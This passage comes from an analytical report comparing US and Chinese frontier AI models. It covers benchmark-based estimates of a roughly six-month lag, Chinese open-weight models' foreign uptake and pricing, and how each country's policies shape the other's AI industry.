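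| UK AISI | Best open-weight model and the best closed ones on hacking tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the best closed models, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests.

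V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own report puts V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. Its result differs from CAISI's mainly because of the choice of tests. CAISI reports nine sets of tests for V4 Pro. On six of them, in mathematics, science and ordinary programming, it was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three, which covered hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages, it was 33 to 39 points behind. Two of those three use unpublished tasks, so developers couldn't have prepared for them. CAISI isn't neutral, but it had committed to its tests before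 it saw the results.

Epoch AI, which is independent of both governments, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index in December 2025, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute had earlier estimated the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

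Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which can mislead readers. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% in April. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a record low of 6%, from Bloomberg Intelligence. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, again the lowest on record. These figures depend on which tests the researchers chose. When most leading models score above 90% on a test, their scores can't differ by much, even if one model is far better at work the test doesn't cover.

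Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, as scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Some people nevertheless thought K3 had closed the gap with US models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on it "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

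Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still, coming fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind the leader (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

The best Chinese models are probably about half a year behind the best that American companies have released. That lag may represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. Mowshowitz writes that the months are "denser now" because the leading models improve faster. These comparisons exclude unreleased models.

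### Customers abroad

Chinese companies have found foreign users despite being half a year behind. Gul reports that within a year of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo family accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached OpenRouter's top three within weeks. These figures overstate the Chinese share of paid use, because OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also leave out everyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

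The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Nobody has a reliable figure for their share of the world market.

Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. According to a Huxiu summary of another CNAS report, *Red Lines*, some Chinese models on OpenRouter cost about a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. CAISI compared the cost of completing the same tasks and found a smaller gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro ranging from 53% cheaper than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it uses many more words to reach an answer.

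China's government benefits from open-weight distribution but does not seem to have planned it from the start. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the models, together with China's proposals for governing AI, as a "potent offering" to other countries. The committee goes further and calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But Liang had commercial reasons to publish DeepSeek's weights, and the companies had to argue for open publication. In the summer of 2026, officials were discussing whether to restrict such releases.

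### How each country's fears feed the other's

Many critics of the AI race describe a loop in which American leaders say China is racing to AGI and use this to justify building faster and restricting exports. The restrictions then push Chinese companies towards their government, which makes the original claim look more accurate. Good evidence supports some of these links, but others are guesses.

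| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders cite China as a reason to hurry | Statements by OpenAI, Amodei and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, who warned of an "AI arms race" | Documented |
| Fear of China makes American laboratories go faster | They also compete with one another for customers and investors | Conjecture |
| US restrictions push companies towards Chinese suppliers | Zhipu can't legally buy American chips without a licence, and has trained a model on Huawei's | Documented for Zhipu |
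| US restrictions push companies towards state money | Carnegie reports that limits on American investment made it harder to raise capital | Plausible, but not true of every company |
| US restrictions make Beijing supervise companies more closely | Supervision of DeepSeek tightened after R1's success | Conjecture |
| Closer ties to the state lead to calls for more restrictions | The House committee cites state policy and capital | Documented |

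American AI companies have a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese AI. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. A Chinese preface to the translation on Huxiu goes further and says that American reports about security threats serve to lobby for suppressing China. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and Liang and Tang Jie do say they want to build AGI, but their ambitions are weak evidence of Beijing's.

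The link between US restrictions and state money also has clear exceptions. MiniMax raised money from foreign sovereign wealth funds in July 2026, and DeepSeek took most of its state money when it had more offers than it could use. Zhipu fits the pattern better, because three groups of local government investors backed it within about three months of the US decision to add it to the Entity List. But it already had state shareholders, and city governments had their own reasons to back it.

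Foreign pressure can also lead Beijing to relax its control over AI companies. The US chip controls of October 2022 came just before ChatGPT, and Carnegie thinks that together they persuaded officials to relax their rules so that Chinese companies could catch up. The controls therefore helped give founders more freedom, at least for two years. The best explanation for the tighter supervision of DeepSeek in 2025 is that the company had become valuable, and officials might have wanted to protect it even if Washington had never restricted chips.

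Chinese AI companies and US policy influence each other, and the best-documented example involves open models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, says that China has organised its AI industry around developing models openly and putting them to use quickly, with steady state support and while partly constrained by chip controls. Cheap open models then spread in the United States, and the House committee now wants to track them, build American alternatives and punish illicit distillation, which means training on another model's answers without permission. According to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that do this with American models.

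Sanctions on Moonshot would test whether American pressure makes Chinese AI companies more dependent on the state. Moonshot makes one of the strongest open models in the world, and it has been so short of chips that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. If it lost access to foreign customers and rented American chips, Chinese state-owned companies could replace both, but they might ask for more say over its research than DeepSeek gave its investors.
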